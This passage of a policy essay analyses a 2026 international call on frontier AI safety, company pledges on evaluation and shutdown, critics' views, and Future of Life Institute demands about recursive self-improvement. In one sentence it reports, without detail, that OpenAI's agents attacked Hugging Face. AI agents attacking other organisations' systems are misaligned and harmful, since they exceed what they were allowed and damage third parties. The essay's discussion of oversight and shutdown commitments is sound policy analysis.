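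The companies' promises are carefully hedged, but more specific than anything they had said in response to the Call. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets in a few evaluators might therefore not have to change anything. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the situation when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both companies signed. No company appears to have said that it changed its testing because of the Call.

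No government seems to have proposed a UN General Assembly resolution to create the institution or to begin formal talks on it. A proposal may come after the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, but the governments that asked UN members to explore an institution could already have circulated a two-page outline as a first step.

Norway has done more at home than most. On 13 November its digitalisation ministry appointed an expert group to quickly assess how AI affects the country's basic security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that, on the day Norway announced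 the group, EU leaders in Dublin discussed how to boost Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned about the technology for several years.

### Is the Call toothless?

Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told NRK a week after the launch that the call involved no treaty, no commitment and no possibility of sanctions. He called it a promise to want to make rules rather than actual rules. He thought politicians needed to show that they were acting, although they knew they had no power over American companies.

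Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company explores or develops. He saw the Call as more evidence that Europe prefers regulating to innovating. He accepted that such appeals may have some long-term value, but said the AI race is happening now. According to Eriksen, Støre conceded that the United States and China must be involved for international control to succeed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised the same doubt the day after the launch.

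Langford is right about the law. Goodwin is right that the signature controls nothing, but the governments of the same European leaders passed the AI Act, which controls part of what American companies do in Europe. His complaint about innovation is also fair, but incomplete. A Europe with its own leading laboratory would have more influence, but also a company lobbying it for lighter regulation.

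The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Call and asked for much more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Anthony Aguirre, described the week's statements at the UN as an inspiring "groundswell" (Aguirre, 2026). He then listed what every country should do immediately: license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, make executives criminally liable if the harm is serious, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

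A government can do most of the things on that list alone. Aguirre's criticism is therefore better than Langford's, because the signatories made three requests of companies and other governments when they could have promised to act themselves. The EU, for example, could pass a liability law without Trump's consent. The criticism applies less well to small countries. If Moldova shut OpenAI out, it would barely affect the company, and Moldovans would lose a useful product.

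The signatories would also be unable to bring about the halt on their own. Aguirre and the institute's policy director are both most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a direct reply to the Call, the policy director argues for pressing companies to limit its use immediately (Brakel, 2026). This work happens inside a few laboratories, most of them American, long before there is a product to keep off the European market. The signatories could threaten to ban the resulting products, but a company that expected to build something far more powerful than its competitors had might take that risk.

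Those who see the Call as a useful first coalition can point to what happened in Paris. A group of mostly middle powers issued demands in September, and by November three G7 governments and two of the leading American laboratories had accepted softer versions of several of them. The Call was only one of several causes, since Macron was already working on the subject and the summer's incidents had frightened people who had never heard of Støre's initiative. Still, the organisers already had a text, a list of willing countries and a working relationship with Macron and Carney when the others wanted to act.

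The Commission could now open a case against an American developer for skipping an evaluation. This would advance the first request more than another ten signatures would, and it would show whether Canada, Australia and Singapore would support the Commission once the United States began to retaliate.
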